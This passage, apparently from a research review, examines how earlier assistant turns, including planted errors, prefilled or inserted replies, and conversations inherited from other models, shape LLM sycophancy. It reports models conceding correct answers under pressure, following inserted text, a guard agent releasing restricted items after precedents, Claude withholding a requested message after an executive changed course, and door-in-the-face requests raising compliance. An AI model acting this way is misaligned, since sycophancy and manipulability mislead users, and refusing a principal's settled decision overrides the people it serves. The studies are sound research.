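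About half of the first answers were wrong by design, so many of these changes were improvements. But the eight models also abandoned right answers, and did so more often when the answer was in the assistant's turn of a conversation (45% of follow-ups, on average) than when it was one of two texts to compare (31% of comparisons).

The user's wording made a bigger difference than the set-up. A follow-up that said only "The answer should be C" (or whichever letter applied) succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% when the user asked the model to assess the alternative. Both messages gave just the letter, with no argument. An experiment that moves a claim from the first message to the second can easily change its tone as well, and these figures suggest that a change of tone could outweigh any effect of the earlier answer.

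These studies disagree partly because they change different things. Kumaran and colleagues keep the advice but hide the model's earlier answer, so their result comes closest to isolating the effect of seeing that answer. Islam and colleagues and Ping and colleagues add an answer, which turns the user's claim from a suggestion into an objection. Seeing the answer may make the model less likely to accept the claim, while being contradicted makes it more likely to. Grok's results fit a strong effect from the answer, and Claude's fit a strong reaction to the objection. Kim and Khashabi leave the answer in place and change how the disagreement is presented to the model.

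In a related comparison, Huang and Cai put the same user opinion either in the first message or after a verdict planted in the assistant's turn. Deference to the opinion was slightly lower after the planted verdict, at 0.37 rather than 0.43 in the Instruct version of OLMo-3 7B and 0.41 rather than 0.46 in the Think version.

In all three studies, the conversations with a challenge belong to one cell of the crossed design's extra row, the one with an answer that stands. The comparison conditions fall outside the design because they either have no earlier assistant turn or put its content in the user's message. Adding a conversation with the same challenge but "Acknowledged" in place of the answer would separate the effect of the answer from the effect of making the claim later. Comparing this conversation with the ordinary one would measure the first effect, and comparing it with the opening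 claim would measure the second.

### Repeating a planted error

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a wrong answer has more influence when it appears more often in the assistant's earlier turns. The user simply repeated the question, and the assistant appeared to have given the same wrong answer each time. Across six sets of multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of three small open models fell by 10% to 42% after one planted error and by 24% to 62% after five. When Gemma 2 9B answered hard science questions incorrectly, it chose the planted error 70% of the time after two copies, 90% after five and 99% after ten, compared with 56% after one wrong suggestion from the user. Chance alone would give about 33%, since each question has three wrong options. On controversial claims, three commercial models reversed their usual position in 28% of replies when the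 opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer and in 18% when the user expressed it, but on coding problems the user's errors did more damage. These results show that a longer record of errors can have a larger effect even when nobody pushes back. But the user also asks the question more times as the errors increase, and a model may take each repetition as a sign of what kind of answer the conversation calls for. Planting five neutral replies to the same repeated question would show how much of the effect comes from the asking. The planted errors also differ from concessions because the assistant didn't give up a correct answer to make them, and copying the same text from five earlier turns is simpler than extending a concession to a new claim.

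## Evidence from continuing conversations that another model began

Anthropic tests its models on real conversations. It takes chats between users and an older Claude model and has a newer Claude model write the next reply. The newer model is therefore continuing from replies it didn't write, which often contain concessions.

### Anthropic's stress tests

In December 2025, Anthropic published results from two of these stress tests, both using conversations that users had shared through the Feedback button on Claude.ai. In one, users had described struggles with mental health, suicide or self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 continued 91% of these conversations appropriately and Sonnet 4.5 continued 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The other test used conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, and measured how often the new reply corrected course. Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the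 time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

The low sycophancy figures partly reflect how Anthropic chose the conversations. For that test it took a broad set of older chats without filtering for bad replies, so some of them probably needed no correction. If those chats count towards the total, even a perfect model would score below 100%. Assuming that Haiku never corrected a conversation needlessly, its result implies that at least 37% of the conversations needed correcting. Opus 4.5 would then have corrected roughly 10% to 27% of those, which is still a low rate.

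For a test published in April 2026, Anthropic selected chats about personal guidance in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave the new model part of each one, and graded its reply. On this test, Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice. Mythos Preview halved the rate again, and both models also improved across personal guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 had alternated between answers as the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 explained that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

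Choosing conversations in which an older model failed can exaggerate a newer model's progress. If some of the chats came from Opus 4.6, they were ones where it had done badly, while none were chosen because Opus 4.7 had failed. Part of the improvement could then come from the selection.

Anthropic also publishes a system card, a report on safety and capabilities, with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 repeats the self-harm stress test. Opus 4.6 had the best result, but within the margin of error of Opus 4.5. The self-harm section of the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, covers single messages and whole conversations but has no stress test. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptibility to prefills. Although that susceptibility wasn't measured with the stress test, the two results suggest that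 a model can become less sycophantic overall without becoming less dependent on the content of its own turns.

### Does consistency explain the low rates?

Anthropic says these tests are difficult because the model "reads this prior dialogue as its own and tries to maintain ...", and compares the task to steering a ship that is already moving. This explanation is close to the idea of precedent, since it assumes the model accepts the earlier replies as its own and lets them guide the next one. The stress tests don't measure whether the model does either of these things.

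A general tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies doesn't explain the results very well. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 91% of the self-harm conversations, which Anthropic had selected for inappropriate replies, but in only 10% of the sycophancy conversations. It also did better than Sonnet 4.5 on self-harm but worse on sycophancy. If one model simply had a stronger tendency to stay consistent, it should have done worse on both tests. Anthropic's training of each model on each subject seems to matter at least as much.

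Anthropic attributes the sycophancy ranking to training. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 to make it warmer. The self-harm test also suggests that training has a large effect. Anthropic first published a score of 70% for Opus 4.5, then corrected it to 91% after finding that the first figure belonged to an earlier version of the model. The earlier replies alone can't explain this 21-point difference between two versions on the same test.

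These results don't rule out a record effect within each model. In a separate audit, another Claude model played the user for dozens of exchanges, and the tested model wrote all its own replies. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1. So Opus 4.5 was rarely sycophantic when it wrote all the replies itself, even though it rarely corrected course in conversations another model began. We'd expect this pattern from a model that seldom makes the first concession but follows earlier ones. The audit's simulated users and different scoring method could also explain the contrast.

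The users' messages could also explain a low rate of correction. Someone who has spent ten messages describing a partner's faults has given the model a one-sided account, and a new model might take that person's side even if it saw none of the older model's replies. The low rate could therefore come from the user's messages, the new model's trained warmth, the older model's replies, or all three.

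### The missing comparison

A swap experiment on the same conversations could separate these causes, with versions in which resistance or neutral filler replaces the older model's concessions.

Users' messages from real conversations make sense after every version of the assistant's earlier replies less often than scripted messages do. For example, "Thanks, I knew you'd agree that he's manipulating me" makes no sense after a refusal. The easiest solution is to replace only the last reply and use conversations where the user's next message fits either version, such as "Should I send him this text tonight?" This would measure the effect of one concession instead of the combined effect of all the earlier ones.

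The scoring would also have to change. The December test counted corrections, but after a reply that resists user pressure there is nothing to correct. Grading whether the new reply is sycophantic, as in the April test, works for every version.

Suppose that a model's new reply is sycophantic in 80% of the conversations with the original concessions. If the rate were still 75% when those concessions were replaced with resistance, the users' messages and the model's training would explain most of the sycophancy. If it fell to 20%, the earlier replies would be the main cause. The same experiment could separate a model's warmth from its dependence on earlier replies. A warmer model should have higher rates in every version of the conversations, and a model that depends more on earlier replies should have a larger gap between versions.

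The unfiltered December set may already contain conversations in which the older model resisted, but those probably also differ from the others in subject and user.

### Do models take inserted turns as their own?

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have tested a separate question, whether a model accepts an inherited reply as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) started with 1,527 questions that each offered a harmless choice, such as indie or blockbuster games. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only those for which it made the same choice every time. For Opus 4.5, that left 652 questions.

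The researchers then inserted text arguing for one of the options at the start of the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a complete earlier turn. The earlier turn is the closest to a swap experiment. After that turn, the user acknowledged the answer and asked for one final choice. In the main tests, the model itself had written the inserted text on request, so its style was fairly natural.

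Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. When the inserted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5's detection rate ranged from 9% for complete earlier turns to 35% for reasoning. It never claimed that text it had written itself was inserted. Four of the eight models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, almost never detected inserted text.

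These figures depend on how the question is asked. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, or received an explanation of how prefilling works and what to look for, its accuracy on opposing earlier turns rose from near chance (50%) to between 69% and 72%. In a separate test, the researchers replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models only to continue. The models almost never objected, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted.

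Models usually accept an inserted turn as their own, which seems to support the first half of Anthropic's explanation. But they may say "I wrote that" by default when nothing looks wrong, and a model that says so hasn't necessarily treated the text as its own when writing its next reply.

The final choices are more informative. When an inserted earlier turn chose the option Opus 4.5 had rejected seven times out of seven, the model returned to its usual preference only about a third of the time. When the earlier answer was its own, it switched in about 1% of cases. This is a large record effect without any pushback. It may be unusually large because a language model's preference for indie games has no consequences, and a quiz mark or a medical fact should be harder to shift.

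In most of the cases where Opus 4.5 went back to its preference, it still accepted the inserted turn as its own when asked. In one example, the inserted turn had praised open-plan offices, but the model chose a private nook, explaining that "my first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially". Accepting an earlier reply as its own is therefore not enough to make the model follow it. The model must also treat that reply as settling the new question.

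### Style affects detection and preference affects the answer

Wang and colleagues also had other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, rewrite the inserted text in their own styles while keeping its arguments. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds by only about 1.7. For Gemini 3 Flash, the foreign style made no difference, but opposing its preference multiplied the odds by 3.7.

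The pattern was nearly the reverse for the model's final choice. When the text opposed the model's preference, the odds that the model would depart from it were 6.5 to 32 times higher, depending on the model. Once the researchers accounted for this, foreign style had little effect on the choice, even though it made the Claude models much more likely to say that a turn wasn't theirs.

This weakens the second half of Anthropic's explanation. If models followed earlier turns because they took them as their own, turns they were more likely to disown should have influenced them less. The explanation could still hold, because the question about authorship came after the final choice. A model might not consider who wrote a turn until someone asks. It might also conclude that it didn't write a turn because it has since changed its mind. When Opus 4.5 detected an inserted earlier turn and explained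 why, about half of its explanations mentioned a contradiction, typically between that turn and its latest answer.

In another experiment, the researchers warned Opus 4.5 in advance that its turns might contain inserted text. It then returned to its own preference 17 to 45 percentage points more often. This may not show that ownership matters, because the warning also told the model to refuse to be steered by content that wasn't its own. An instruction to be firm might have had the same effect without changing what the model believed about authorship. After the warning, Opus 4.5 also abandoned 12% of its genuine earlier answers, up from 1%.

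Models may also disown a turn because its content is bad. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 transcripts of an assistant taking harmful actions, it disowned 88% of them. The researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 taking such actions, so they couldn't tell whether it would have disowned those too. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to accept authorship of successful coding attempts than of failed ones. In a swap experiment, a model might similarly disown an embarrassing concession but accept a firm, correct refusal from the same outside source.

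### Models copy habits from replies they didn't write

A model can also pick up features of another model's replies without any decision to be consistent. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) switched models halfway through conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol answered the first four user messages, and a different model answered the rest. A simulator wrote the user's messages in advance, so they didn't depend on the replies. Tian then used a classifier that recognises a model from its writing.

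When a model continued another model's conversation, the classifier's odds that the earlier model had written the new reply rose by a factor of more than 600 (6.5 in log-odds). The effect was still present six turns later. Very little of it came from repeated phrases. When DeepSeek took over, only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in its replies also appeared in the earlier conversation.

To find the cause, Tian changed the style of the earlier replies but kept the user's next message the same. Restating the replies in another model's words removed much of the shift. Rewriting them in the style of a third model moved the new reply towards that model by 2.0 in log-odds, or 1.1 after Tian excluded paraphrases that had probably lost content. The recipient was therefore responding to the style of the earlier replies, though it had written neither the original nor the rewritten version.

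The commercial models were harder to influence. When they continued conversations that smaller open models had begun, GPT-6.1 Sol shifted by only 0.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 4.0, while open models shifted by 6.8 to 12.9. These results concern only style, and a model could adopt another's tone without becoming as willing to give way. But tone and agreement can be hard to separate, since an assistant that picks up a habit of opening with "You're absolutely right" has already partly conceded.

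Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, looked at what models do as well as how they write. They gave AI agents series of linked tasks, such as buying several products that had to fit together and stay within a budget. One model handled the earlier tasks, and another took over with the full history, including the first model's reasoning. For each habit, they measured how far the second model moved from its own usual behaviour towards that of the first:

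$$s = \frac{v_{\text{inherited}} - v_{\text{own}}}{v_{\text{source}} - v_{\text{own}}}.$$

Here $v_{\text{source}}$ is the first model's average and $v_{\text{own}}$ is the second model's average when each works from its own history, and $v_{\text{inherited}}$ is the second model's average after it inherits the first model's history. If the first model normally types eight-word searches, and the second normally types four-word searches but moves to seven words after inheriting the first model's history, then $s$ is 0.75.

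In the shopping tasks, each model's habits shifted toward those of the model whose conversation it continued. Qwen3.5-27B normally checked its work and mentioned the budget more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but when it continued the small model's conversations, it did both almost as rarely as the small model. When the small model continued the large one's conversations, it did both more often, and its success rate on the remaining tasks rose by about 35 points.

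A better history also contains better purchases, which could make later tasks easier. Choi and colleagues therefore compared only runs in which both histories succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks. Performance still generally changed in the same direction, but by less. Two successful histories could still differ in useful details, so copied habits may not explain all of the remaining change. Removing the reasoning from the history reduced the transfer of habits, which suggests that fewer habits would transfer in ordinary chats, where the earlier reasoning is usually absent.

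These two studies provide a simpler explanation of sycophancy than precedent. A reply that concedes is an example of how the assistant in the conversation behaves, and a model may follow that example regardless of who wrote it. Resistance could carry over in the same way. If the assistant has checked each claim carefully so far, a model that continues the conversation may check the next one too.

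### How borrowed replies bias the record effect

Most swap experiments have to use some text that the tested model wouldn't have written at that point, whether a person, another model or the same model following instructions wrote it. Such text can make the record effect look smaller or larger than it is.

If the model recognises a concession as foreign and ignores it, the effect looks too small. Suppose that it does this in a share $d$ of the conversations with concessions and then behaves as it would after neutral filler. In the notation of the swap experiment, the measured record effect becomes

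$$p_c(k) - p_r(k) - d\,[p_c(k) - p_n(k)].$$

In the invented example, the rates after four pushbacks were 62% with concessions, 44% with filler and 30% with resistance, so the true effect was 32 points. If $d$ is 9%, the lowest detection rate for Opus 4.5, the measured effect is above 30 points. A foreign style could raise $d$ considerably. Multiplying the odds of detection by 4.7 would raise $d$ from 9% to about 32% and reduce the measured effect to 26 points. The measured effect would fall further if the model reacted against the foreign concession and became firmer than it is after filler.

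These calculations assume that a model gives less weight to any text it would deny writing if asked. The results on foreign style suggest that it often doesn't, so the real loss may be smaller. But *Thought Branches* found that text from outside a model's own reasoning changed the outcome less than text resampled from that model. The size of this bias probably depends on the task.

Better arguments in a borrowed refusal, by contrast, can inflate the measured record effect. Suppose a stronger model writes the resisting replies for the quiz and explains carefully how a capital differs from a famous city. The tested model may then reject Vancouver because it has learned the distinction or picked up the habit of checking, rather than because it refused earlier. If this lowers the rate of giving way after resistance from 30% to 20%, the measured effect rises from 32 to 42 percentage points. Concessions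 from an unusually agreeable model would also inflate the effect if the tested model copied their tone.

The two errors can offset each other. If the model disowned a third of the concessions and the better refusals were in place, the measured effect would be about 36 points, close to the true 32, even though the results for both kinds of record would be wrong. If the model also discounted refusals written by another model, the measured effect would shrink again.

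Anthropic's stress tests could have the first error. The inherited replies come from older Claude models, which probably write much like the new model, so the new model may rarely recognise that another model wrote them. When it does, it may abandon them more readily than its own concessions. The rates of 10% to 37% would then overstate how often these models correct sycophantic conversations they began themselves.

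An experimenter can measure the bias by varying the content of the replies and their source independently. The tested model would write one concession and one refusal to the same message, and another model would rewrite each in its own style without changing the arguments. If the gap between concessions and refusals is the same for both sources, the other model's style isn't distorting the result. To measure the effect of the arguments, the experimenter could add two refusals from the same source, one with a full explanation and one that keeps the mark without explaining why.

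## Evidence from varying the speaker, the topic and the scope of the earlier reply

A well-matched swap experiment can show that earlier concessions make a model concede more often, but not why. Precedent is only one of at least five possible explanations for the gap between the two records. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary something else, such as who made the concession or what it covers.

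### Five explanations and how to separate them

Suppose the assistant in the twenty-question quiz has allowed a point for Sydney, and the student now asks for one for Vancouver. The model may allow it because it copies the pattern of its last reply. It may treat the concession as evidence about the facts, for instance that a country's best-known city counts as a correct answer. It may lack the correct argument, since a reply that concedes usually leaves out the reasons a refusal would have given. Or it may follow precedent, treating its decision on Sydney as binding.

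The concession may also change what the model infers about the student. "It's too low" only repeats the first complaint after a refusal, but after a concession it also shows that an extra point didn't satisfy the student. A swap experiment therefore can't hold constant what the student's words imply about the student, even though the words stay the same.

Five changes to the conversation help separate these explanations. The experimenter can credit the concession to another marker, ask about something unrelated, such as whether spiders are insects, have the assistant withdraw the point for Sydney without giving a reason, have it call the point a one-off exception, or have a different student send the last message. The table shows how each change should alter the record effect if only one explanation were true.

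| Explanation | Another marker conceded | Unrelated claim | Withdrawal without a reason | One-off exception | Different student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a pattern | Stays | Stays | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |
| Evidence about the facts | Stays | Goes | Goes | Shrinks | Stays |
| What this user wants | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays | Goes |
| Missing argument | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
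| Precedent | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes | Stays |

Crediting the concession to another marker is the best test for precedent, because only precedent predicts that this change removes the effect. Using an unrelated claim separates copying and inference about the user from evidence and the missing argument. Copying and inference about the user make nearly the same predictions until a different student takes over. The withdrawal must give no reason, because explaining why Sydney isn't the capital would also supply the missing argument.

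These predictions assume that a model does only one of these things. A real model may do several at once, and then several of the changes would each shrink the effect, but none would eliminate it. The studies below each make one or two of the changes, mostly in conversations without repeated pushback.

### Crediting the earlier position to someone else

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale between two options. For each dilemma, they chose a position that the model hadn't preferred and added a line to the prompt presenting it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as adopting the position if it then gave that position a higher probability than the one it had originally preferred. For the three older models in the table, adoption depended heavily on whose answer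 the position was said to be.

| Model | Model's own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |

In the other five models, the gap between the model's own answer and another AI's was only 5 points (GPT-5.4) to 27 points (Qwen-3.7-Max).

A smaller test on 20 dilemmas varied the wording of the line about the model's own answer. The line began "Note that your previous answer was", and Wang and Koch removed "Note that" and "your" separately and together. GPT-4o adopted the position 81% of the time with both, 24% with only "your", 13% with only "Note that" and 11% with neither. Qwen-3.7-Max adopted it about as often with only "your" (36%) as with the full line (33%), compared with 10% with neither. The wording made little difference to GPT-5.4.

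Copying can't easily explain these gaps, because the planted position was the same each time. Precedent and evidence both can. The evidence explanation is plausible because a moral dilemma has no correct answer to look up, and a model's own previous answer is a better guide to its preferences than another AI's. The planted position also appeared in the prompt rather than in an assistant turn, so a model might treat it as a hint that the user expects consistency.

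Wang and Koch also tested whether the adopted positions would last. They restated the planted position in a separate prompt and added an argument for the model's original preference. Seven of the eight models kept only 26% to 47% of the adopted positions, while Qwen-2.5 kept 86%. These results contradict their discussion, where they write that models gave up the position in only a minority of cases.

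About 24% of the positions GPT-4o adopted survived a challenge, whether the prompt had credited them to the model, the user or another AI. If the model had treated its own answers as binding, it should have abandoned fewer of the positions credited to it. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o adopted few of the positions credited to another AI, and those were presumably the ones it was most likely to accept. The challenge also came in a separate prompt that didn't show that the model had adopted the position, so the test can't show that adopting a position makes a model defend it.

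*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) found that attribution also mattered for factual questions. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, the researchers showed it an argument it had written, on request, for a wrong option. On average, seven models dropped the right answer 48.7% of the time when nothing identified the author, and 55.7% when the prompt named the model as the author and placed the writing in an earlier session. The rate rose in every model, from 0.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, which nearly always switched anyway, to 18.7 in Qwen3.5-4B. But the study only compared naming the model with naming no author, and crediting the argument to another model might have raised the rate too.

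In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) made the missing comparison. Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 questions that it answered correctly only some of the time, and Ni then told it that another participant had chosen a different option. The model's original reasoning and answer appeared either as its own previous turn or in the user's message as another participant's solution, and Ni found almost no difference between the two.

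When the model received advice without seeing its earlier answer, it ended up wrong on 27.6% of the questions it had first answered correctly. When it could see its own reasoning and answer, the figure was 1.9%. After subtracting the errors that occurred without any advice, Ni estimates that showing the model its own text reduced the effect of the advice by 22.3 percentage points, compared with 22.2 when the same text was credited to someone else. When the advice included a persuasive false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. The data can't rule out a difference of about five points between the model's own text and the same text credited to someone else, but most of the protection didn't depend on the model taking the text as its own.

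This seems to conflict with the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that a visible first answer no longer influenced the model when the prompt credited it to another model. A possible reason is that Ni showed the reasoning as well as the answer, and a good argument is useful whoever wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues showed only the answer, which left the model little reason to trust it except its source. Ni also tried showing only the answer, but when it came from another participant, about a fifth of the model's replies hit the length limit, so the comparison is unreliable.

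The prefill study by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also weakens the case for precedent. When earlier turns were written in a style unlike their own, models disowned those turns but were not much less likely to follow them.

### Treating a concession as evidence

A reasonable reader of the quiz conversation might trust the earlier marks. The model might too, and a wrong concession would then mislead it as a textbook error misleads a student. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that much sycophancy about facts works like this. They think models revise their answers in response to any claim in the conversation and simply give a user's unsupported claim too much weight.

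Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) answered multiple-choice questions that came with a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed this claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it came from the user. They also followed it more often when the source's stated past accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. However, they followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than one from a neutral third party, so the user's position has some influence of its own.

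Shapira and colleagues then tried to remove the incentive to please the user. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, which is evidence against simple approval-seeking. However, they also told the model in both cases that its score depended only on being correct, which may have reduced approval-seeking even when the user could see the answer.

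None of the sources in this study was the model itself, but the same approach could test whether a model's earlier concession acts as evidence. If it does, a concession should have more influence when it looks more trustworthy. The model should give way more often after a concession that followed a fresh check of the facts than after one that followed a third identical complaint. If the concession acts as a precedent instead, this difference should be smaller, because a precedent can bind even when the reasons for it are poor.

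The study also shows why resistance to users is hard to interpret. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. In half of the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 was also rejecting useful corrections. A small record effect in such a model might mean only that little in the conversation changes its answers.

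If models generally treat their own statements as binding, they should also favour them over a user's conflicting statements. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 52 models on conversations in which the user and the assistant assigned different colours to the same objects or different numbers to the same letters. Both sides provided the same amount of information and spoke last equally often. The model then had to state the colour or number. Pan and colleagues scored each model from −1 (always choosing the assistant's value) to +1 (always choosing the user's).

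GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to +0.8, meaning they chose the user's value about nine times as often as their own. Claude 4 models, GPT-5 models and most models trained to reason before answering showed little or no preference. In further experiments on two small open models, training on human preferences increased the preference for the user's value, while training on written reasoning reduced it. Models not trained as assistants showed no clear preference.

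These results count against a general rule that models stick to what they have said, but they are weaker evidence about concessions. The number assigned to a letter is arbitrary, and a user who assigns a new one may be giving an instruction. The assistant also makes no decision under pressure in its earlier turns, so a later reply has no such decision to follow.

### Inferring what the user wants

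A model can also infer from earlier turns what kind of user it is dealing with. In Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), this seems to make models resist the user's latest request. The user, a simulated executive, had removed a senior employee in a reorganisation and discussed the decision with the model for ten rounds. In some conversations the executive stayed firm, in others wavered but kept returning to the original decision, and in a third group came to regret it. The executive then reversed course and asked for a message carrying out the new decision.

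Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of 45 conversations, Kimi K2.6 in 26, GLM-5 in 34, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 each, and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When Yang sent the same requests without the ten rounds of discussion, all five models tested (Gemini was no longer available) wrote the message every time. Claude resisted reversals in both directions, refusing to help bring Alex back after a conversation against it and to close off Alex's return after a conversation in favour of it.

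Most of the replies that withheld the message asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Of these 49 replies, two judge models both classified 44 as citing the executive's own earlier statements or commitments. Kimi wrote the message in 8 of 15 conversations when the executive had been firm about keeping Alex out, but in only 4 of 15 when the executive had wavered before settling on the same view. Kimi may have treated the earlier doubts as a sign that the new decision wasn't settled either.

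Still, the conversations contained Claude's own assessments and advice as well as the executive's statements. Claude's replies cited what the executive had said, but it may have resisted because it was defending its earlier advice. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep the executive's ten messages and replace Claude's replies with neutral filler. If Claude still withheld the message, the executive's words would be enough to explain its resistance.

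In the quiz, the model's guess about what the student wants could make it more or less likely to give way. A student who has complained three times seems to want a higher mark, but an opening request for strict marking gives the model a reason to refuse. To measure the effect of precedent, an experimenter could include the request for strict marking in every version of the conversation. If the model still gave way more often after earlier concessions, a mistaken guess about what the student wanted would be a less likely cause.

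### Losing the correct argument

In Ni's experiment, the model's answer alone protected it from a bare wrong suggestion about as well as its answer with the reasoning did. Against a persuasive false argument, the answer alone gave 8.8 points less protection. This fits the missing-argument explanation, but the replies with reasoning were also longer and in a different format, so Ni doesn't attribute the difference to the reasoning alone.

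The same reasoning can do harm when the answer is wrong. Without an earlier reply in view, the model corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers when told the right answer without an explanation. With its own mistaken reasoning in view, it corrected only 23.3%. Part of this drop occurred because seeing the reasoning also made the model less likely to correct itself unprompted. After allowing for that, the drop is still about 40 points. When the suggestion included a correct explanation, the model accepted it 71.4% of the time even with its mistaken reasoning in view.

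A concession with an excuse, such as giving Sydney a point because it is the best-known city, resembles that mistaken reasoning. An assistant influenced by its own excuse may need an argument against it as well as the right mark. Across eleven models, Huang and Zhang found that explanatory text in the assistant's turn does more to preserve a verdict when nobody objects than to protect it against pushback. An experimenter who supplies an argument against the excuse should therefore test it with and without the student's objections.

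### Unrelated claims, exceptions and withdrawals

If a model copies the verdicts in its earlier replies, those verdicts should affect its judgement of unrelated things. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) appears to test this. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, online comments or meals. Each conversation already contained 5 to 50 verdicts on other items, mostly yes in some conversations and mostly no in others. The user never expressed an opinion. Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points, no larger after 50 verdicts than after 5, and concludes that models follow their own earlier answers.

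The figures don't support that conclusion well. Temkit defines a positive score as a move towards the more common verdict in the conversation. After mostly-no conversations the average score was −0.113, which by that definition means the models said "no" less often. Temkit reads the minus sign as a move towards "no", but in a separate check of the probabilities behind the answers, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B became more likely to approve code after both kinds of conversation. The earlier verdicts evidently affected the models, but the models don't seem to have copied them.

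Simhi and colleagues found that carryover shrank sharply when they shuffled the topics. Simple copying doesn't easily explain this result either, but shuffling also separated questions of similar difficulty, which could have contributed to the drop.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tests precedent more directly, though it studies an AI agent applying a policy rather than an assistant under pressure. The agent is a guard that decides which items to release. Some items look restricted but aren't, so releasing them is correct. After releasing one of these, many models became more likely to release an item that really was restricted. The researchers suspected that the guard was treating its correct decision as a precedent, so they edited its history to test this.

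Changing the guard's earlier action changed its later one in most of the affected models. A single release was enough, and three more added little. The effect also lasted when several ordinary items came between the look-alike and the restricted item. When the earlier exception concerned a different rule, the increase in violations was less than half as large in some models, and in others violations became rarer than with no earlier exception. If the guard were merely copying the act of releasing things, the rule involved should have mattered less.

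When the researchers wrote each item's status next to it, the effect fell by at least 87% in every model tested, and by more than when they restated the rule, where they compared the two. The guard may have treated its earlier release as a precedent. A judge can decline to follow a precedent when the new case is different, and the written status shows the guard that difference. But the guard may instead have used the earlier release as evidence of a similar item's status, which it no longer needed once the status was written down. Crediting the earlier release to another guard would help decide between these explanations.

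For the quiz, this suggests writing "not the capital" beside Vancouver before the student asks for the point. If a model then stopped giving way, its earlier concession hadn't committed it to accepting answers it knew were wrong. We can't predict from the guard study whether this would work, because the guard's earlier decisions were correct and nobody was pressing it to change them.

The nearest evidence on withdrawal comes from rules that users set and later cancel. In *StateWise* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, still followed a cancelled rule on 11% of later turns, counting only rules that a reply would seldom follow by accident. It relapsed about five percentage points more often when the researchers asked it, before each reply, to list the rules in force. The model may have been copying its own earlier replies that followed the rule, which were still in the conversation, but so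 was the user's original instruction. Also, a user cancelling a rule isn't the same as an assistant withdrawing its own concession.

### When the earlier reply was a refusal

An assistant's earlier resistance should also have a scope. If it refuses one request and the user then asks for something smaller, the refusal may or may not cover the smaller request. Social psychologists call this sequence the door-in-the-face technique. In the original experiment, published in 1975, 50.0% of people who had refused a larger request agreed to a smaller one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller request.

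Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tried the technique on nine models in August 2026. Each of the 60 smaller requests was for a negative opinion about one institution of a certain kind. The larger version was for a ranking of all such institutions, presented as objective fact. The models declined the larger version at least 82% of the time. Jordan made the smaller request under four conditions: on its own, after the model had answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, after it had received the larger version, and after it had received a larger request on another topic. Each model received each request ten times under each condition, and a reply counted as compliant only if two judge models agreed that it was.

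| Model | On its own | After a harmless exchange | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
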